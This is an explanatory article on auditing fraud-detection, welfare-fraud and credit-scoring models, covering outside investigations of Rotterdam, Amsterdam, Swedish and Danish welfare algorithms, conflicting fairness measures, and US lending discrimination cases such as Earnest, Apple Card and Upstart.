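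The strongest public evidence for these models comes from Ant International, whose model has about 7 billion parameters. In the eight weeks when no model intervened, the 0.5 percent of payments it scored as riskiest contained 29.8 percent of the bad ones, compared with 7.4 percent for the same share scored by boosted trees. At the base rate in the earlier example, the trees would catch about 15 frauds per 100,000 payments and flag 485 honest ones. The new model would catch about 60 and flag 440, so honest customers would gain much less than the company.

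Each model then made real decisions on randomly assigned payments for ten weeks, with the same quota. Chargebacks, as a share of the money processed, were 28 percent lower with the new model than with the trees. The count missed disputes whose records arrived more than 11 days after the test ended.

Pretraining could make selective labels less of a problem. Ant's pretrained model, given a quarter of the labels, outperformed the same network trained from scratch on all of them. A company that needs fewer labels could more easily collect them through random checks. But the final stage of training still relies on recorded outcomes, and past decisions can also be inputs. *TREASURE* (2025), another Visa model, uses the codes that banks send when they decline a payment. If a bank declines an honest customer's payment, the code could make that customer's next payment look riskier.

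Models that use payment histories are harder to inspect, because a rescoring test like the one on Rotterdam's model needs an input that the auditor can change. A payment history may have no entry for sex or ethnicity, yet a network might infer either from where someone shops. Companies also publish less than an auditor would need. Revolut reports only relative gains, such as 16.7 percent higher precision, which could mean that the share of correct flags rose from 10 to 11.7 percent or from 60 to 70 percent. Ant does not disclose its model's detailed architecture or how it built its datasets, though it plans to share more with selected third parties.

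Researchers can still examine what a network has learned. Han and colleagues mapped a network's internal representations of 2,880 payment histories annotated by people. One cluster consisted mostly of attempts to evade fraud controls, typically by retrying at the same shop within minutes, sometimes with a different card. Honest customers might do the same when their bank wrongly refuses a card. The map shows that the network detects this behaviour, but not how often the network confuses the two groups.

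Gains in accuracy don't always justify making a fraud model harder to read. In *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (2026), boosted trees with hand-made inputs had an AUC of 0.9245, and adding a pretrained network's representations lowered it to 0.9205. *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) compared seven ways of feeding details such as email domains into a fraud model and found that the choice affected AUC by only about 0.01. One of the readable methods sorts domains into tiers by their past fraud rates. An inspector can see which tier a customer's domain is in and challenge it, although the tiers still depend on which frauds earlier investigators found.

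## Four welfare fraud models examined from outside

An inspector who can read a model's inputs can challenge them, but few outsiders get that access. Journalists and campaigners have examined fraud models in four European welfare systems and obtained something different each time.

| Welfare system | What outsiders obtained | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | The model, its code and its training data | The results of investigations |
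| Amsterdam | The model, its code and counts of errors by group | Individual records |
| Sweden | The results of 6,129 investigations | The model, its code and its inputs |
| Denmark | Redacted documents on four models | The models, their code and any data |

### Rotterdam: a model without outcomes

Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its model and code but withheld the training data, citing privacy. It sent charts of the 315 inputs instead. In the source code of the page that displayed the charts, the journalists found real records, without names or postcodes, that the city had left there by accident.

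Access to both the model and the records made it possible to rescore people with altered data. In one test, the model was 2.22 times as likely to put people in the high-risk group when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good.

About 20 inputs concern language, and changing only one of them understates the effect. Failing to meet the city's language requirement, for example, made a person more than 1.5 times as likely to count as high risk as having met it 720 days earlier. Linked inputs must also be consistent, so a record can't list two children for someone it marks as childless. The team found more than 130 such rules and built them into its tests. Some altered records may still describe unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a small child, and scores for those records are weak evidence of how the model treated real recipients.

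Comparing groups directly gives different results from changing one trait and rescoring. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the team gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from circumstances that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship. The direct comparison understated the effect of gender. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing gender alone moved scores by almost 0.02.

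Small penalties for individual traits added up. The team edited two copies of the data so that everyone in one was a migrant mother and everyone in the other was a single Dutch man, and also changed other traits that had raised or lowered scores. The model was more than five times as likely to flag the mothers as the men. The team chose these profiles because it expected a large gap, so the figure shows how large the gap could get rather than how the model treated a typical migrant.

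Age mattered more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Even if investigators had picked those 52 at random, a fraud rate of 50 percent among them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Some of the data came from investigations of whole groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, so the 52 may not have been typical of young recipients.

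Lighthouse Reports didn't have the results of the investigations, so it couldn't tell whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often, or how often the model flagged them wrongly. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks had found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 percent of recipients. If "50 percent more accurate" means 50 percent more breaches found among the same number of people, about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would have been investigated without having broken one.

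Rotterdam had written a script to check whether the high-risk group contained too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The script could have revealed problems earlier, but the city confirmed that it never ran it. The city says it changed the model's inputs four times before its own tests led it to suspend the model in 2021, a year before Lighthouse Reports received the model. It accepted the overall findings and, after criticism, concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

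### Four ways to count errors

Amsterdam supplied the outcomes that Rotterdam had withheld. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers a model that selected new welfare applications for closer investigation. The model used 15 inputs and flagged applications scoring above 0.56. None of the inputs recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background, but the designers knew that other inputs could act as proxies for them.

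The table converts the error percentages for the model's first version into counts per 1,000 applicants. "Worth investigating" is the city's label and doesn't mean that the applicant committed fraud.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
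| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

An auditor can calculate several measures of fairness from these counts. The model is fair by a given measure if the two groups have the same figure.

| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flags, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
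| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |

A critic and a defender of the model could both read the same table correctly and disagree about which group it is biased against. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate have a 44 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants, which the critic could cite as bias against non-Dutch applicants. The defender could reply that a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants are wrong, so if anything the model is too hard on Dutch applicants.

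People had the same argument about COMPAS, a model that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica found that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk as white ones. The company that developed COMPAS rejected both the result and the measure. Researchers have since proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, some of which conflict.

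### Why the measures conflict

The conflict in Amsterdam comes from a difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that is worth investigating. There are two ways to work out the share of all applicants who get a wrong flag, and they must give the same answer:

flag rate × false discovery rate = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For non-Dutch applicants, the left side is 0.5304 × 0.3333, or 0.177. Dividing by the false positive rate of 0.4388 gives 0.40, so the base rate is about 60 percent. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives 0.53 and a base rate of about 47 percent.

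Suppose the flag rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate were each equal for the two groups. The base rate is the only other term in the equation, so it would have to be equal too. Since the base rates are 60 and 47 percent, at least one of the three measures must differ. The only exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, because both sides of the equation are then zero whatever the base rates are.

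This rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow all the gaps. Suppose a new model flagged 80 percent of the applicants worth investigating in each group and 10 percent of the others. With the same base rates, the gap in flag rates would fall from 18.5 percentage points to about 9, the gap in false positive rates from 18 points to zero, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 points to about 4.6. Conflicts between the measures matter most when a city can't make its predictions more accurate and can only redistribute its errors.

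Denmark's data ethics council reaches a similar conclusion in *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (Dataetisk Råd, 2026). The council says that removing every kind of bias at once is often difficult and sometimes impossible, and that authorities should know which kinds they are accepting when they start using a model.

The base rates can also be questioned. Amsterdam admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers were quicker to call a non-Dutch application suspicious, part of the difference between 60 and 47 percent would reflect that tendency. Both rates are also far above the roughly 7 percent of people whom caseworkers flagged in ordinary work.

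### Amsterdam's correction and its live test

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. An unnecessary investigation can mean handing over bank statements or receiving a home visit, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on how efficiently the model finds cases.

Even this standard leaves non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate worse off, and they could reasonably object to it. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, the false positive rate would be 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 28 percent for Dutch ones. The rates differ because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants have nothing to investigate, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

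The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

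To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. In a made-up example, the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom are worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom are. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the other 60 Western applicants as 0.83, the share of Western applicants worth investigating rises to 50 percent. Swapping the two weights for non-Western applicants lowers their share to 50 percent. Inputs that stand in for nationality then become less useful for predicting who is worth investigating.

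On the test data, this made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in their false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to reduce.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model to screen all incoming applications for about three months. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and make more of them worthwhile, but investigations mostly increased and the chance that one was justified barely changed.

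Lighthouse Reports has a good explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, a far higher share than among real applicants, so the threshold was probably too low. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The live applicants may have differed from those in the test data, and chance may have contributed because the pilot was so short.

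The city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project and consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, which criticised it sharply. The city had also chosen a type of model whose calculation people could read, and it still began the pilot confident that the model was fair. Counting errors among live applicants showed that the model was unfair by the city's own standard.

Lighthouse Reports dates the decision to shelve the pilot to late November 2023 and, in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The model's official public description, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, marks it as out of use since September 2023. The entry still lists more equal treatment and better judgement than staff among the model's advantages and doesn't mention the pilot's results, so someone relying on it alone would get the wrong idea of how the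 model performed.

### Sweden: outcomes without a model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. It used a machine learning model to choose which applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes three years of attempts to get information about the model. The agency refused to release the data, but its supervising inspectorate, which had used the same data for a critical report in 2018, handed it over.

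The data cover 6,129 people the agency investigated in 2017 and record whether investigators found a mistake in each application. The model chose 5,082 of these people, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random.

The 5,082 cases alone have the problem of selective labels, but the random sample makes the data useful by providing a base rate for each group. It also provides each group's share of all applicants, which is needed to calculate flag rates. Men made up 43.94 percent of the sample, so Lighthouse Reports estimated that about 430,000 of the 977,730 applicants were men.

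In the random sample, women made mistakes no more often than men, but the sample is small. If a fifth of applications contain a mistake, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for women and 4 for men. That could hide a small difference, but probably not one large enough to justify selecting women 1.5 times as often.

| Groups compared | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Ratio of shares of flags that were right |
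|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below to above the median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The agency could defend the results in the last three rows by pointing out that its flags were right more often for the groups it flagged more. It can't use that defence for women, because its flags were right less often for them than for men. The model also selected women more often and wrongly flagged them more often, although they made no more mistakes than men.

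All these ratios compare small probabilities. The model selected about 1 in 190 applicants for investigation, with rates of roughly 0.6 percent for women and 0.4 percent for men. Most people in every group were never investigated, but the extra investigations still affected people who had done nothing wrong.

Lighthouse Reports had neither the model nor a list of its inputs, so it couldn't find out why the model treated the groups differently. The data also came in five separate versions, one for each characteristic, that couldn't be linked, so the team couldn't check whether women with a foreign background fared worse than either women or people with a foreign background in general.

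### How the Swedish model would have passed

The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the inspectorate's method. It later wrote its own fairness procedure, which Lighthouse Reports obtained and applied to the 2017 data.

The agency first compares each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. A group fails if its share doubles or halves, or changes by more than 30 percentage points. For groups that fail, the agency then compares their share of all the model's selections with their share of the correct ones. If these differ by more than 10 points, the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

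People with a higher education were the only group to fail the first check, because their share had halved. They passed the second, so the agency would not have had to change the model.

The limits allow large disparities. Women made up 56 percent of the random sample and, going by the ratio in the table, roughly 66 percent of the people the model selected. The model would have failed only if men's share had halved, from 44 to 22 percent, with about three and a half times as many women as men selected.

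The later check is also lenient. Suppose a model selects 100 men and 100 women, and is right about 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Women make up 50 percent of the selections and 40 percent of the correct ones. The difference is exactly 10 points, so the model passes even though it is wrong about 60 percent of the women it selects and only 40 percent of the men. In practice the agency wouldn't run this check, because a model that selects equal numbers of men and women would pass the first one.

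The agency didn't dispute Lighthouse Reports' findings or method. It argued that being selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That argument is less convincing because an investigation is itself a burden. The agency also wouldn't explain why it had written an equal treatment procedure for something it doesn't consider a disadvantage. It said it uses the procedure, but refused to say how often or to release any results.

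The agency also defined fraud loosely. To estimate how much fraud there was, it took a random sample of applications and counted every one with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without finding out whether the parent had meant to cheat. By this rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the share falls to just over 6 percent. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two, saying the answer would help people commit fraud.

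The model stayed in use for years after the inspectorate's report. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry in June 2025, seven months after Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their findings. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency stopped using the model during the inquiry, and the authority closed the case in November 2025 because the risk had ended. The authority therefore never ruled on whether the model discriminated. The agency said it had stopped to check whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. It had no plans to resume, partly because employers now report absences directly. The outcome audits had found a gap while the model was in use, but the agency acted only after outside pressure, and perhaps because of the new law.

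### Denmark: documents without data

Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish authority that pays family benefits, pensions and several other benefits, was reportedly using up to 60 models for fraud detection and other purposes by 2019. Outsiders could not run the models and had no data on their outcomes, but researchers for Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) obtained redacted documents on four of them.

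One of the models, Really Single, looks for people who claim extra child benefit or pension as a single person but may be living with a partner. It repeatedly splits claimants by details such as the size of their home, and counts those who are quickly separated from everyone else as unusual. Someone living alone in a very large home might stand out, as might someone sharing a small flat with many others. The model therefore searches for unusual people as a proxy for dishonest ones.

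The authority blacked out the weight of each input but left in a chart of Shapley values, which shows how much each input affects the scores. Amnesty International could see that inputs about housing and unusual living arrangements had a large effect. Income also had some effect. According to the documents, it was meant to find people whose reported income was too low to live on alone.

Amnesty International combined this with research on who lives in larger households. In a 2022 study, 3 percent of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 14 percent of older Arab people and 41 percent of those from Pakistan. If the model treats large households as suspicious, it probably flags older people from these minorities more often.

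That suspicion is reasonable, but a Shapley chart can't confirm it, because an input's effect on scores doesn't show how evenly the input is spread across ethnic groups. The documents didn't explain how the authority calculated the housing score, and the researchers had no counts of flags by group. They could establish that the model relies on household patterns, but not how many more people from minorities it flags or how often those flags are wrong.

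Documents can reveal some faults without outcome data. A model for detecting fake jobs in maternity benefit claims had learned from only 25 to 30 known fraud cases, all from 2016, which is too few to support general conclusions about who cheats. Another model, Model Abroad, estimates the strength of people's ties to other countries to find those who have moved away without reporting it. It uses citizenship as an input, and the documents show that the authority concentrated on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty International considers this direct discrimination by nationality.

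Udbetaling Danmark replied that citizenship carries little weight and on its own can indicate only weak ties to a country. It said the control follows up on people only if they have weak or no ties to Denmark as well as medium or strong ties abroad. If that is right, citizenship alone doesn't trigger an investigation, but it could still decide the outcome for someone near the threshold. Someone with access to the model could measure how often this happens by rescoring everyone as a Danish citizen.

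The authority also rejected the finding that the models have discrimination built into their design, and said that a caseworker reviews every case before any action. It reported that 54 percent of the cases its control unit opened with Really Single in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. This false discovery rate is for everyone combined, so the rates for individual groups could differ widely.

Officials told Amnesty International that they test for fairness by keeping the true positive rate roughly equal across groups. This is the share of actual fraud cases that the model catches, so it doesn't count people who did nothing wrong. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who commit fraud and 900 who don't, and the model catches 50 of the fraudsters in each. The true positive rates are equal even if the model also flags 30 honest people in one group and 300 in the other.

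The test also requires demographic information to go with the risk scores, which the authority told Amnesty International it did not have. To calculate a true positive rate, the authority would also need random checks to estimate how much fraud the model misses. The authority said it had not kept records of its fairness tests, so outsiders can't find out how it ran them.

### What the agencies refused to release

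Rotterdam refused to provide outcomes, so error rates could not be compared. Sweden withheld its model and inputs, which ruled out rescoring. The Danish authority withheld nearly everything and rejected a proposal for a joint audit with Amnesty International.

In *How We Did It*, an article for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Amnesty International's researchers describe the Danish authority's two main reasons for withholding information. The authority said that the data were too sensitive and that details of the models would show fraudsters how to avoid detection. It also said that it overwrites the list of high-risk cases, so no history exists. Deleting old scores protects people's privacy, but it also destroys the evidence someone would need to show that the model had treated them unfairly. Amnesty International suggests keeping totals for each group instead.

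The Swedish agency relied even more heavily on the risk of fraud to justify secrecy. It refused to say whether it had trained its models on random samples or how many people they had flagged. When the journalists asked for figures that they knew the agency had already published in its annual reports, it said they were confidential. It also withheld fairness results for demographic groups, although learning that the model flags women more often gives a woman no practical way to avoid being flagged. The agency wouldn't explain how these results could help anyone cheat.

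Agencies have a stronger case for withholding inputs and thresholds than for withholding error counts. If an agency revealed that it looks for people with several registered housemates, for example, some claimants could change their registration. But a rescoring test needs the inputs, so an agency that keeps them secret should at least let someone it trusts run the test.

Some authorities have run their own comparisons. In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that screens benefit claims and found significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality. Computer Weekly reported that the public learned of this only because campaigners obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request.

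Amsterdam shared results without sharing personal data. Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real records, and the city sent back only totals. The totals grouped applicants in eight ways, by characteristics such as gender, age and citizenship, at each stage from training to the pilot. Any authority that holds outcomes and demographic data could do the same.

The arrangement depends on trust, because the city could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But city staff couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and some of the new figures for the corrected model differed from the published ones by more than rounding could explain. The differences didn't change the findings, but they show that a city can lose the ability to reproduce its own audit within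 a couple of years.

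## Credit models and discrimination in lending

Lenders get better feedback than welfare agencies, because every borrower eventually repays or defaults. But they get it only for people they approved, so selective labels are a problem here too. Even with complete records, a model that predicts default well can still lead to lending that the law forbids or the lender never planned.

### How accurate predictions can exclude people

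Credit models have less information about people with "thin files", who have few loans or payments on record, than about people with long credit histories. That alone can produce unequal lending. In a made-up example, half the applicants in each of two groups have a 4 percent chance of default and the other half have a 20 percent chance. The model is meant to sort applicants into a safer and a riskier half, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of default is at most 10 percent.

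| | Long histories | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| People the model sorts correctly | 90% | 60% |
| Default rate of those rated safer | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Default rate of those rated riskier | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Approved | 50% | 0% |

The two groups are equally creditworthy, and the predicted default rates are correct on average for both. Yet the lender refuses everyone with a thin file, including those who would almost certainly repay. Noise can also favor the group with less data. If the lender accepted risks of up to 14 percent, it would approve everyone with a thin file and still only half of the others. The thin-file group is at a disadvantage when the lender accepts only borrowers who are clearly safer than average.

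In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, such as minority and low-income borrowers. Most of the extra noise came from sparse credit reports rather than the form of the scoring model, so a better algorithm trained on the same reports would do little to reduce it. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for all groups would remove about half of the gap in approval rates.

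Inputs that don't mention race, such as an address or a school, can also stand in for it. Suppose a lender deducts points from anyone who attended a college where more than 10 percent of former students default on their loans. If 40 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of white applicants went to such colleges, the penalty affects Black applicants about 2.7 times as often. This input may well help to predict default, but at a college with a 12 percent default rate, the penalty also applies to the 88 percent of former students who don't default.

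### The disparate-impact test

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits credit discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. Under a long-standing standard that applied until July 2026, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes this standard in its analysis *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

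One test for discrimination in lending starts by comparing approval rates between groups. If a lender approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. To reach 0.80, the lender would have to approve 48 percent of Black applicants.

The ratio of two groups' approval rates can mislead when there are few applicants. With only 50 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 percentage points or more about 7 percent of the time. With thousands of applicants, chance isn't a serious explanation for a gap that large. The ratio can also hide large differences when most people get a loan. Approval rates of 97 and 90 percent give a ratio of 0.93, which looks reassuring, but the second group is refused more than three times as often as the first.

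Even if the ratio is low, the lender can argue that it needs to avoid bad loans and that its model helps, for instance by showing that people with low scores default more often. This is usually easy to show for a model trained to predict default. A single input is harder to defend. If the model already uses an applicant's income, debts and payment record, adding the average default rate of the applicant's college may improve its predictions very little.

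The remaining question is whether another model would serve the lender equally well with less effect on the protected group. Such a model is called a less discriminatory alternative, and most of the technical debate is about how to find one.

### Equally accurate models with different effects

Accuracy measures how many mistakes a model makes but not whom they affect. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 100 people who would have repaid. If 70 of those people are Black under one model and 45 under the other, a team that checks only accuracy will not see the difference.

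A lender using boosted trees can end up with one of these models by accident. Suppose splitting on time in the current job reduces the training loss by 1.02, and splitting on rent payments reduces it by 1.01. The algorithm chooses time in the job because it always takes the larger reduction, however small the difference. If Black applicants change jobs more often than other applicants but pay their rent just as reliably, this choice affects who gets a loan while barely changing accuracy, and a large model contains thousands of such choices.

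A lender can look for alternatives by retraining the model without one input at a time or with different settings. It can also change the objective by adding a penalty for unequal outcomes:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap in approval rates

When λ is zero, the algorithm cares only about prediction. As λ rises, it gives up more accuracy to narrow the gap. The made-up lender from the earlier example might end up with these options:

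| Model | Defaults per 1,000 loans | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Without the college's default rate | 50 | 59% | 48% | 0.81 |
| With a large penalty for the gap | 58 | 57% | 52% | 0.91 |

Under the old standard, the lender would have struggled to justify keeping the current model once it knew about the second. The case for the third model is less clear. If each default costs $5,000, the eight extra defaults add an average of $40 per loan, and the people who default are worse off too. Whether that model meets the business need "as well" depends on how strictly one reads those words.

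Plaintiffs rarely have the data to search for a less discriminatory model themselves. Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and their colleagues therefore argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that lenders should have a duty to make a reasonable search before deploying a model.

### Objections to the search

The most far-reaching objection is that the search is itself discriminatory. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, issued in August 2026, argues that the only reliable protection against disparate-impact claims is to balance outcomes by race. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that threw out a promotion exam because of the racial make-up of those who passed. Scalia thought that laws pushing employers into such decisions would eventually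 conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Defenders of the search reply that the candidates in *Ricci* had already taken the exam, whereas a lender that compares models before launch takes nothing away from anyone. The lender applies one model to every applicant, and race is not an input. This reply works well for a lender that drops an input of little value. It is less convincing for a model trained with a large penalty, because the lender has then used racial data to shape every score and accepted more defaults to change the racial result.

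Lenders also complain that the search has no natural end, because there is always another model to try and a plaintiff with more computing power might find one that the lender missed. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas partly agree, concluding that no purely numerical definition will work and that the legal test has to be whether the search was reasonable. But for linear models, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a method in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024) that either finds a less discriminatory model or proves that none exists within set limits on performance.

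A lender that tries hundreds of models will also find some that look fair by chance. It can guard against this by testing the chosen model on applications that were not used in the search. Amsterdam's experience suggests that even this may not be enough when the pool of applicants changes.

The racial data are also uncertain. US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race for consumer loans other than mortgages, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses, as Meta does for housing advertisements. The FTC calls this method "dodgy" and points to criticism of its high error rates for minorities. The FTC also lists the four-fifths rule (the 0.80 threshold) among the methods it considers suspect.

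Errors in estimating race can make a gap in approval rates look smaller than it is. Suppose 20 percent of the people an auditor counts as Black are white, and 5 percent of those counted as white are Black. If the true approval rates are 60 percent for white applicants and 42 percent for Black applicants, the auditor would measure about 59 and 46 percent, a ratio of 0.77 instead of 0.70. This assumes that the misclassified people are typical of their own group. If white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods are poorer than other white people, the method could overstate the gap. The FTC is right that the estimates need checking, but their errors don't account for every disparity.

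### Earnest and the college default rate

The student lender Earnest used an input much like the one in the example. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement set out in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* and announced in the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking any law, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

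Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average default rate at each college. The state alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. Although the announcement describes Earnest's models as artificial intelligence, this one was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen by hand. Such a model is interpretable but can still have a disparate impact.

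According to the state, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair lending rules, but the officer never received one. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, without considering whether they could repay.

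Earnest's underwriters added to the problems, because until 2018 they could override the model. One might, for example, offer better terms than the score supported to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state found no written policy on when to make such exceptions. It alleges that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans partly to replicate earlier refinancing decisions, much as a fraud model can learn to reproduce past investigators' judgments.

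Investigators found all this with legal powers that researchers and journalists don't have, and the settlement cites Earnest's internal policies and chat messages. The investigators also had a good idea of where to look, because federal officials and private plaintiffs had objected for years to lenders' use of college default rates, as Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) note in *Disparate Impact Lives*, an analysis for the law firm Paul Hastings. They add that the issue had faded as lenders changed their practices. The settlement gives no approval rates by race, so outsiders can't calculate a ratio or judge how large the alleged effect was.

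Earnest must stop using college default rates and college rankings as inputs. It must also test its lending models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. For each applicant, it must keep the inputs, the prediction, the decision and, if it made a loan, the repayment history. An auditor would need those records to rerun the model and check its errors.

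### Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps, and the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, which issued the card.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department reviewed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. In the complaints it examined, the bank could explain its decisions by factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many people who complained had assumed that spouses with shared finances should get the same terms. But the bank assessed each person separately, and someone who mostly uses a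 partner's account may have a much thinner credit file.

The couples' experience justified an investigation but was weak evidence of discrimination. Spouses share household wealth but can have different credit histories, and the model used credit history. The regulator could compare large numbers of men and women with similar credit records, which nobody else outside the bank could do.

Such a comparison can't show that the credit records are fair. If women have thinner files because banks once put household accounts in their husbands' names, adjusting for file length removes the effect of that practice from the result. The inquiry cleared the bank under the law, but a woman who has managed half of a household's money for decades could still reasonably feel that the system underrates her. The department also criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had left people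 guessing at the reasons for their credit limits.

### The monitoring of Upstart

Upstart supplies banks with a machine learning model for personal loans that considers applicants' education and work as well as their credit history. For its February 2020 report *Educational Redlining*, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University on a five-year loan of $30,000.

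The group ran this small rescoring test without access to the model. It showed that the college affected the price for the invented applicants, but it couldn't show whether Upstart's real Black customers paid more or were refused more often. Upstart disputed the group's conclusions, but in December 2020 it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor.

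The monitor had access to Upstart's model and data, and published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found a statistically and practically significant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. It then searched for alternative models and found some that would narrow the gap. When the monitoring ended in March 2024, the monitor and Upstart still could not agree on how much accuracy a less discriminatory model could lose and still count as a valid alternative.

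Statistical uncertainty makes that disagreement hard to resolve. Suppose one model has a default rate of 5.0 percent on 10,000 test loans and an alternative has 5.2 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the test can't show that the alternative is worse. A civil rights group could say that the lender has no proven reason to reject it. The lender could answer that, on its best estimate, the alternative would still lose it money, and that 0.2 percent of several billion dollars in loans is millions of dollars. More test data would reduce the uncertainty, but the two sides could still disagree about how large a gap justifies rejecting the alternative.

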